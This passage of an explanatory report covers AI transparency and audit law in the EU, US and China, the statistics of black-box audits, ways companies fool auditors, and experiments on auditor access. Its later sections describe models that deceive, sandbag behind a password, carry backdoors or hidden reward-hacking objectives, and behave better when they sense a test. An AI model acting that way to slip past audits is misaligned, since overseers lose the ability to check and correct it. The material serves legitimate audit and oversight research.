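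A second voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order signed in June, lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that in August the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework for these reviews. Outsiders cannot judge what a favourable review means without seeing the review criteria.

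### China's checks before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require more before launch than the EU or US laws do. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, these requirements cover most public chatbots.

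A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and has people check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The company can run these tests itself or hire someone else to do it. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also questioning models directly as part of the review.

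Authorities can inspect a service once it is running, and the company must explain its training data and algorithm and provide technical help. The measures rely on other Chinese statutes for fines, and otherwise allow warnings, orders to correct a problem and suspension of the service.

The Chinese system shows that a government can demand a test result before the public can use a model. But many of the test questions concern political content, including challenges to the state or its official values. A pass is therefore partly evidence of successful censorship, and a foreign user learns little from it about bias or dangerous abilities.

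### The duties side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026. Maximum penalties are for companies.

| Law and status | Who is bound | What they must disclose | Who may check, and with what access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: in force | Providers of chatbots and generative systems; professional users who make deepfakes | That the user is dealing with AI; that content is artificial | Authorities; no outside audit required | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
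| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: in force | Developers; extra duties above the systemic-risk threshold | Public summary of training data; documentation on request; serious incidents for systemic-risk models | Commission or its experts, through an API, source code or other technical means | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools: due 2 December 2027 | Vendors and employers | Vendor's documentation to authorities; employer's notice to applicants | National authorities, with documents and data first and source code only if these are not enough | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
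| Digital Services Act: in force | Designated platforms and search engines | Risk assessments and audit reports, with redactions | Yearly independent auditor, with data, premises and answers; vetted researchers, with data; Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53: in force | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | State offices receive reports; no audit required | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
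| New York RAISE Act: due 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus ownership and contacts | New state office receives reports; no audit required | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315: due 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers; audits above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, audit results | Yearly independent auditor, with access regulated by the Act | $1 million, then $3 million |
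| New York City Local Law 144: in force | Employers and employment agencies | Summary of bias audit; notice to candidates | Yearly independent auditor, with data on results | $500 for a first violation, then up to $1,500; each day of unlawful use counts |
| White House accord: voluntary | Six signatories | Plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026 | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | None |
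| China's Interim Measures: in force | Providers of public generative services | Security assessment and algorithm filing to the regulator | Regulator, with explanations of data and algorithm and technical help | Suspension of service; fines under other statutes |

For a developer that earns $10 billion a year, the EU's maximum penalty of 3% of turnover is $300 million, while SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. An EU regulator may impose far less than the maximum.

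### One chatbot provider

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers a chatbot in the EU and the United States. It has signed both the EU's code of practice and the White House accord.

In the EU, the company must tell users that they are talking to a machine and mark the chatbot's output. It must also publish a summary of its training data, evaluate the model and keep documentation ready for the AI Office. Under the code, it normally also brings in external evaluators. In California, it must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. Rewriting only the system prompt may not require a new report, because SB 53 leaves the company to explain in its framework which changes are substantial enough to require one. From January 2027, it must file similar documents in New York and Illinois.

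Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 the company discovers that it lost control of the model and that a person died as a result. Nobody else is in danger. The company has 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January, to report to New York. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the same limit for Illinois, where both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General receive the report. The EU code allows ten days for an incident involving a death, until 14 January, and California allows 15, until 19 January. In practice the company has to work to the 72-hour limit, so California gains little by allowing it longer.

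The company has to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to keep its promise under the accord. Its first legally required audit will be under the Illinois law, whose audit duty starts in 2028. Until then, no US state law in the table requires it to let an independent auditor examine the model. The Commission could require such an examination at any time, but the company's users have no right to demand one.

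### One employer

The employer in this example has an office in New York City and buys a CV-ranking tool from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model. The frontier laws do not apply to the employer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use others' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, so that law does not cover the vendor either.

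Local Law 144 applies if an employer relies largely on a ranking of candidates to decide who gets an interview. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor finds the median score of all candidates and calculates what share of each group scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share.

Suppose 300 men and 200 women applied, and 165 men and 85 women scored above the median. That is 55% of the men and 42.5% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 42.5 / 55, or about 0.77. The employer must publish this ratio but can keep using the tool, because the city law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines on employment discrimination generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of a harmful effect. The published 0.77 could therefore help a rejected woman bring a case under another law, although the guidelines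 apply to selection rates, not the share of applicants scoring above a median.

The audit covers past results and can be up to a year old. If the developer changes the model the month after the audit, Local Law 144 does not by itself require another audit. The auditor may also never learn why the women scored lower.

If the employer uses the same tool to recruit in the EU, from December 2027 it will also have to assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses one. An affected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision. The vendor will have to test and document the product, but neither the vendor nor the employer will need an outside audit. New York City's law does require an independent audit, but it gives applicants no right to an explanation.

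### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use its most capable model to write software or do research, for example, for months before selling access to it. Most of the duties in the table start when a model is released or the public begins using it. SB 53's transparency report is due when the developer makes a model available to others, and giving it to an outside evaluator does not count. China's measures cover only services offered to the public.

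The EU AI Act generally applies once a company puts a model on the market. Under its recitals, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The text does not settle whether this exemption covers a developer that uses an unreleased model to improve its commercial chatbot. The developer could argue that this is internal research, and the Commission might reply that the work is essential to the product.

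Under the three state laws, a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of these risks. In California, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the state of another reasonable schedule. In New York, the office must agree to a different schedule. Illinois also requires regular summaries.

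These summaries are confidential in California and New York. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the full assessment or test the model. If a developer reported that its unreleased model posed little risk, the office would have to rely on the developer's account, a warning from an employee or an investigation by the Attorney General. The Illinois audit could provide an independent check, since the frameworks developers must follow cover internal use.

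## What an auditor can and cannot prove by questioning a model

An auditor with black-box access knows a model only from its answers. One bad answer proves that a fault exists, but good answers cannot prove that there is none, because nobody can ask every possible question. Good answers do limit how common a fault can plausibly be, and the auditor can calculate that limit if the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. Otherwise, most of the usual guarantees no longer hold.

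### How many questions are enough if the answers are honest

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a share *p* of all requests. An auditor draws *n* requests at random from real use and finds no dangerous answer. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves:

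(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 clean answers, the probability of a dangerous answer, *p*, could still be as high as 0.03%. In a service that answers 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be zero, but the audit cannot prove it. To lower the limit to 100 a day, an auditor needs 3 million clean answers, and a person or program has to judge each of them. If the judge overlooks one dangerous answer in five, then after 10,000 apparently clean answers the limit is 37,500 dangerous answers a day instead of 30,000.

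To measure discrimination, the auditor compares two groups. Let p1 and p0 be the shares of each group that a hiring tool accepts, and *n* the number of test applications from each group. The measured gap, p1 − p0, has a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(p1(1 − p1)/n + p0(1 − p0)/n)

An auditor can test a tool on n cases from each of two groups and compare the acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true difference, and this distance is the margin of error. The margin is widest when the tool accepts half of each group, and the auditor then needs n = 0.5 × (1.96/margin)^2 cases per group.

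| Margin of error on the gap | Queries per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 190 |
| 5 points | about 770 |
| 2 points | about 4,800 |
| 1 point | about 19,200 |

Many real audits have less data than this. The New York employer in the earlier example had 300 male and 200 female applicants, of whom 55% and 42.5% scored above the median. If we treat them as a sample of future applicants, the gap is 12.5 points with a margin of error of about 9, so the true gap could be from about 4 to 21 points. The published impact ratio of 0.77 does not show this uncertainty.

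### Test questions and real use

An auditor's findings hold only for the kind of request sampled. Records of real requests usually belong to the company and contain private data, so auditors often write their own questions or take them from public datasets. Suppose a tool screens applicants, 2% of whom have foreign degrees, and the test set includes no such applicants. The tool could reject every applicant with a foreign degree, and the test would not reveal it, however many questions the auditor drew from that set.

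*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows how much the choice of questions can affect an audit's result. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk, using a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, then altered sensitive details such as age or sex and counted how often the decision changed. When they put a random value into one of four sensitive fields, 8.1% of decisions changed. When they copied the value from another real customer, between 0.3% and 2.3% changed, depending on the field. The models therefore looked more sensitive to these details when tested with artificial profiles than with realistic ones. A company could also recognise the artificial profiles more easily as a test.

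### What counts as audit manipulation

Let h(x) be the answer that ordinary users get to an input *x*, a(x) the answer that the auditor gets, and *S* the set of the auditor's questions. Audit manipulation takes place if:

a(x) ≠ h(x) for at least one *x* in *S*

If the model's answers vary by chance, the comparison is between the probabilities of each answer. The definition does not require bad intent, so a company that mistakenly sends the auditor's requests to a newer version of the model also meets it.

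*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators without Meta having to filter out scam ads systematically.

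A company can hide unfairness from an auditor by falsifying a few answers. Let *d* be the true gap in acceptance rates between two groups in the audit set, *ε* the largest gap the auditor accepts, and n_min the number of questions about the smaller group. Changing one answer moves a group's acceptance rate by one divided by the size of the group, so the company has to change at least (|d| − ε) × n_min answers to pass. In an audit of 400 applications, half from each group, a company whose gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

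A company can also answer every question truthfully and replace the model afterwards. If the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, the auditor cannot detect the switch by asking them again.

### Why one explanation proves little

An auditor or a rejected applicant might ask the company to explain a decision. Le Merrer and Trédan compare the explanation to one from a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The person can check that they are wearing those shoes, but cannot check whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears them.

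Their proof follows the same logic. Suppose a lender's model uses a forbidden characteristic and rejects an applicant. There is always another rule that rejects the applicant using only permitted characteristics, and the lender can explain that rule instead of the real one. Such a rule is easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted characteristics would reject the applicant. The explanation fits both the application and the outcome, so no test of that explanation alone can show that it is false.

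Comparing several decisions can expose the lie. If two applicants are identical in every permitted respect and get different decisions, the forbidden characteristic must have made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that every discriminating model has at least one. For their credit models, they calculate that a tester would need to try 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding one when changing all four sensitive fields at once, and 2,555 when changing only the field for sex and marital status. The average rates they report imply somewhat smaller numbers, about 110 and 1,700, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude. A company can also limit how many requests each user makes, which makes such a search impractical for most individuals.

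This limits the value of the explanations that applicants in the EU will be able to request from December 2027. An explanation may help someone correct a mistake in an application, but a dishonest explanation can look as good as an honest one. Applicants who pool their decisions are better able to tell the difference, as is an authority that can inspect the model.

Auditors can also work out their own explanations from a model's answers. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, alter an input many times and record how the output changes. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, SHAP needs about 500 extra requests per decision and LIME needs 5,000. The paper's own method needs none, because it learns from existing decisions which characteristics best predict the outcome. But a characteristic that predicts a decision may not have caused it, and the method doesn't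 protect against a company that has falsified the decisions.

### Audits meant to survive a change of model

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether an auditor can choose questions so well that a later change of model would not matter. Let *H* be the family of models that the company might use, μ(h) the gap between two groups under a model *h*, and *m* the auditor's estimate of that gap. After the audit, the company can switch to any model in *H* that still gives the recorded answers to the questions in *S*. The audit is manipulation-proof to within *ε* if:

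|μ(h′) − m| ≤ ε for every such model h′

A random sample often fails this test. Suppose 800 women apply and the auditor queries the tool on 400 of them, chosen at random. The tool accepts 200, so the auditor estimates the acceptance rate for women at about 50%. The company then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 400 and rejects the other 400. The acceptance rate falls to 25%, although every recorded answer is still correct.

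Choosing questions carefully helps if the family of models is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that the tool ranks the 800 women by a known test score and accepts everyone above some cutoff. Each question about the woman in the middle of the remaining range halves the number of possible cutoffs. After ten questions the auditor knows the decision for all 800, and the company cannot change any of them without contradicting a recorded answer.

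Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that needs the fewest questions in the worst case among strategies that use no randomness, but computing it is infeasible for realistic families of models. They also give a more practical method that comes close, but it requires repeatedly training new models during the audit. Their guarantee depends on the auditor knowing which family the model belongs to and on the company never changing an answer it has already given.

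### Why flexible models are harder to audit

With a more flexible family, each answer reveals less about the others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied the extreme case, a family so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions. The gap between two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. After an audit, the range of gaps that a switch could still produce is:

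2 − (s1 + s0)

Here s1 and s0 are the shares of each group that the auditor has asked about. If the auditor has covered 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. The formula depends only on the number of questions, not on which people the auditor picks, so no strategy can do better than random sampling, which does badly in this case. The same is true for an auditor who does not know the family at all.

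Real models are less flexible than that, so Godinot and colleagues ran experiments on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. They tried 500 settings of four kinds of model, from simple linear formulas to large collections of decision trees, and audited 10% of the people each time. More flexible models left a wider range of gaps possible. On two of the datasets the range came close to the maximum of 2, while simple models on the larger datasets left little room for manipulation. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

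Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated the least damage that an auditor with a limited number of questions has to accept. Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the company would change to widen the gap as far as possible, *B* the number of questions, and s_max the size of the larger group. Even against the best choice of questions, a fully flexible company can widen the gap by at least:

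(N − B) / s_max

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the audited tool accepts 500 men and 450 women. To widen the gap as much as possible, the company would accept the 500 rejected men and reject the 450 accepted women, changing 950 decisions. If the auditor asks only 400 questions, the company can still change at least 550 of those decisions, enough to widen the gap from 5 percentage points to 60. Preventing any increase takes 950 well-chosen questions.

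This is a worst case, because the formula doesn't account for the company's need for a useful tool, and a tool that accepted nearly every man would be useless for hiring. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with real classifiers, the gap grew less than the theory allows, and the growth shrank as the auditor asked more questions. But the formula also assumes a fixed list of people. A hiring tool gets new applicants every week, so *N* keeps growing while the audit stays the same size.

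### Hiding the questions from the company

A company that does not know which answers count cannot falsify only those. The oblivious audit that Godinot and colleagues proposed in August 2026 is based on this idea and has three steps:

- The auditor and the company agree on a long list of test cases, and the company records its model's answer to each one.
- The auditor picks a smaller number of cases at random and looks up the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read an entry in a database without the owner learning which one.
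- The auditor calculates the gap from those answers.

The company also has to commit to its answers in advance through a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole table, so it cannot alter them during the audit. The auditor can include "canaries", cases for which the auditor already knows what ordinary users get, for example from the company's public service. If the company has changed a share *r* of its answers, it cannot recognise a canary with probability *q*, and there are *k* canaries, the chance of catching it is:

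1 − (1 − q × r)^k

In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, changing two answers gives an *r* of 0.5%. With five canaries and a *q* of 80%, the auditor would then catch the company about 2% of the time.

In an oblivious audit, the company has to improve the whole list, and by more than the bare minimum, because it does not know which cases the auditor will draw. Let c_min be the number of people in the smaller group on the list, and δ the risk of failure that the company accepts. The number of changed answers that lets the company pass with probability 1 − δ is:

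(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × c_min

Here *d* is the gap on the whole list, and the square root is the company's safety margin against an unlucky draw. For a balanced list of 2,000 cases, an audit of 400 and a 5% risk of failure, the company would have to change about 220 answers, or 11% of the list, to hide one percentage point. An auditor using five canaries would then catch the company about 37% of the time.

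The theorem guarantees less than it appears to, because it gives a number of changes that is enough for the company to pass reliably, whereas an auditor wants to know the minimum the company needs. If the tolerance is 5 points and the true gap is 6, a company willing to risk failing could change ten answers, bring the gap on the list down to 5 points and pass about half the time. Those ten are 0.5% of the 2,000 answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, with the same 2% chance of detection. If the tool accepts about half of each group, even a company that changed nothing would pass about 40% of the time, because 400 questions are too few to tell a gap of 5 points from one of 6.

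Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for three real datasets, assuming the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness and pass with 80% probability. With 50 canaries, hiding the questions raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for racial differences in the COMPAS data on defendants. For differences between languages in hate-speech detection, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap between languages was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

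The cryptography is fast. One hidden lookup takes about a millisecond in a table with room for a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds in an eight-gigabyte table. The company's main burden is running its model on the whole list, which has five times as many cases as the audit uses in the example above. The method also needs a regulator with the power to impose it and a list that resembles real use. It does not stop a company from treating everyone on the list well and everyone else badly.

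### Tests of which model is answering

A good audit is of little use if the company later serves a different model. Companies can save money by substituting a cheaper model, and field checks have found services that do not match the models they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats checking for such a mismatch as a standard statistical problem. The null hypothesis is that the service's answers follow the same probabilities as the genuine model's. The tester collects answers from both and rejects the hypothesis if they differ more than chance would explain.

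The tests differ in how they measure the difference and in what they need:

- Model Equality Testing compares texts character by character or word by word. It checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. According to *DiFR* (2025), it needs only samples of text from both.
- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer from the service with many, typically 100, from a local copy of the model, and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely over many prompts. The questions should look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider cannot send them to the genuine model.
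- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) asks two services for a single token and compares the probabilities they report for it. It then shuffles the results between the services many times to see how often chance alone produces an equally large difference. This is grey-box access, since the services have to reveal those probabilities.

Honest providers also choose different temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks each word), repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without publishing them. An auditor who allows for only one official configuration may wrongly accuse honest providers, but allowing for many may mean missing real substitutions.

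*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. It uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first picks the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 honest configurations. Among 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older text-based tests never detected such a provider under the same allowance for honest variation. Each test cost less than 16 cents in service fees and took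 a few minutes of computing.

In a setting that imitated ordinary users, *API-TAIL* never detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers with answers from one version of the model's predecessor. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a provider always serves the model it claims to. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested unofficial resellers, gives the same warning about Model Equality Testing.

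The most accurate tests also need the genuine model's weights, which only its developer has if the model is closed. An outsider can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but has no independent reference for checking the developer's service. Comparing that service's answers over time may reveal an unannounced update, but it cannot show which version was the one advertised.

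### Cryptographic proof and its cost

Cryptography could prove which model produced an answer, without relying on statistics or trust. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer sends a mathematical proof that the model with those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

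Proving a model's computation has become much faster but is still slow and expensive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable* (November 2026), Solberg proved the whole computation for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proofs of this kind take 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text. At that price, a service with 100 million such requests a day would spend $6.4 million a day to prove every answer.

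The developer could instead prove which model produced a random sample of its answers, as long as someone else picks the sample after the answers have gone out. Ten thousand proofs a day would cost $640. If all of them were valid, up to 0.03% of that day's answers could still have come from another model, by the same calculation as for dangerous advice. But each proof in *Sable* reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them, or two days' worth, would expose the weights of a closed model.

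Anthropic's FlashProve avoids the leak. Solberg describes it as hiding the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, although by default each proof checks only one token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to read the same text. Song's design reduces the work by checking random parts of each computation. At its default settings, it does not guarantee catching a provider that cheats on just under half of the computation or the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

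Full proofs also require a change to the model. Ordinary processors round numbers differently depending on how they group the work, and a single difference can change a word in the output and everything after it. *Sable* therefore uses a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86% of positions. An auditor would have to test this version, since it is the one the proof covers.

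A valid proof would expose a switch to another model after an audit, but it would not show whether the committed model is fair or safe.

### Which assumptions fail for large language models

Most of the theory of manipulation concerns a model that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to each case on a finite list. A large language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so two different answers to the same question do not show that the company has changed anything. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, an auditor has to submit it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

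A finite list is also unrealistic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. Any audit covers practically none of them, so the formula for fully flexible models leaves the range of possible gaps at 2, the same as with no audit. Knowing the family of models helps little, because large networks can fit almost any pattern and the company can change their behaviour just by changing the system prompt.

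Free text makes the measurement less certain. Changing a "yes" to a "no" moves an acceptance rate by a known amount, and the oblivious audit relies on this. A change in a chatbot's advice can't be measured this way until someone defines a score for the advice, and people may disagree about the score. In a long conversation, each answer also depends on the ones before it, so an auditor learns much less from a hundred replies in one conversation than from a hundred separate conversations.

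The theory also assumes that only the company can treat the auditor differently. A language model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave better than usual, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen even if the company is honest. Hiding the auditor's choice of questions does not prevent it if every question on the list looks like a test.

The simple 3/n limit is more widely applicable than the other results. It holds even when answers vary by chance, as long as the auditor samples real conversations and can recognise a failure. A language model that only sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject" also fits the theory fairly well, especially if the vendor turns off the randomness. In that case the auditor can use the tables and formulas above, but the results apply only to the system prompt and model version in use on the day of the test.

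## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Experiments measure how well auditors do in practice, whereas the mathematical limits on black-box auditing describe the worst case. Researchers take a model whose faults they already know, vary how much of it auditors can see, and count how often the auditors get the right answer.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every input, so they pick the ones they expect to cause problems. They can therefore miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

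With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by running this kind of search on an open model, whose weights they had, and then using the attack on the closed one.

White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. The auditor can therefore find out what the model could do if someone stole it and removed its safeguards.

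Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't flatter them. A white-box auditor can check whether the values the model computes internally differ between conservative and liberal users. If no method can use those values to distinguish the two groups, the model probably can't tailor its answers to a user's politics.

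*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* instead argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. Such access works with any model design and produces evidence about the system itself, whereas documents only describe it. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. How much an auditor gains from further access remains in dispute.

### Access, queries and computing varied together

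The most direct test of how much access an auditor needs is *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), in which Goyal, Cen and Ho varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the computing power available for analysis.

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained it on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the score or probabilities behind that output. The model processes an input in successive stages called layers, and further levels of access added the internal values of these layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The number of weights in the probe represented computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

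In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe saw each classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries. Internal access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for probes with at least 10,000 weights, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points.

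This result is plausible because the fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can detect it by collecting enough of them. An auditor who can send thousands of queries needs internal access even less, because counting the answers gives a good estimate.

The second task was to detect audit manipulation. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer returned the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues substituted the most similar case that had the opposite outcome. If an auditor asked about a rejected applicant, a hiring company might report the result for a very similar applicant whom the tool accepted.

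They measured success by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The probe scored about 0.50 when it had only the model's prediction, and making the probe larger or giving it more queries did not help. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together these bring the average to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains information about it that later layers lose.

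A black-box auditor might still catch a cheating company despite the score of 0.50. The probe evaluated each answer separately, so it could not use canaries or compare answers with those that ordinary users get. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the real internal values for the substitute case. A developer could invent these too, although Goyal and colleagues argue that faking several layers consistently is much harder than changing one answer.

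The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model labelled statements as true or false, under a system prompt with instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the instructions were to deceive and the model mislabelled a statement that it otherwise labelled correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

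Here the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, the probe scored 0.92 using 100 example transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. With no internal layers, it scored 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts. The benefit also depended on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so an access rule based on one model may not suit another.

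The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new kinds, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probe scored 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Auditors of a deployed model rarely know which kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the better guide to how well a detector would work for them.

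A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so about 85% of its alarms are false.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. For example, an auditor who is refused internal access could ask for more queries. This would work well for measuring fairness gaps, but in the manipulation task no number of queries made up for seeing only the prediction.

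### Auditing games

The probes in these tasks targeted a known kind of fault. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team has to find it. In a 2025 game, researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. One failure is weak evidence, and the training data may have mattered more than the weights.

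The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took part in a harder game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave the auditors five versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Two were sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than they could. The team that planted the fault had trained them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors.

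Three or four auditors had 160 working hours in total to question five models and examine their internal values. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers, they classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

Internal access gave the auditors some useful evidence. A probe for signs of deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. But unusual behavior in the normal models also triggered the probe, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust.

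Training was more effective, with a single correct example restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But the new score matters more than the reason for the improvement to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for letting auditors fine-tune models. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in models with a password than in models that sandbag for other reasons.

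The same auditors also played an easier practice game, in which the other team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging. Black-box methods mostly worked there, though the auditors missed one model. Their success depended partly on how hard the other team tried to deceive them.

### Automated auditors

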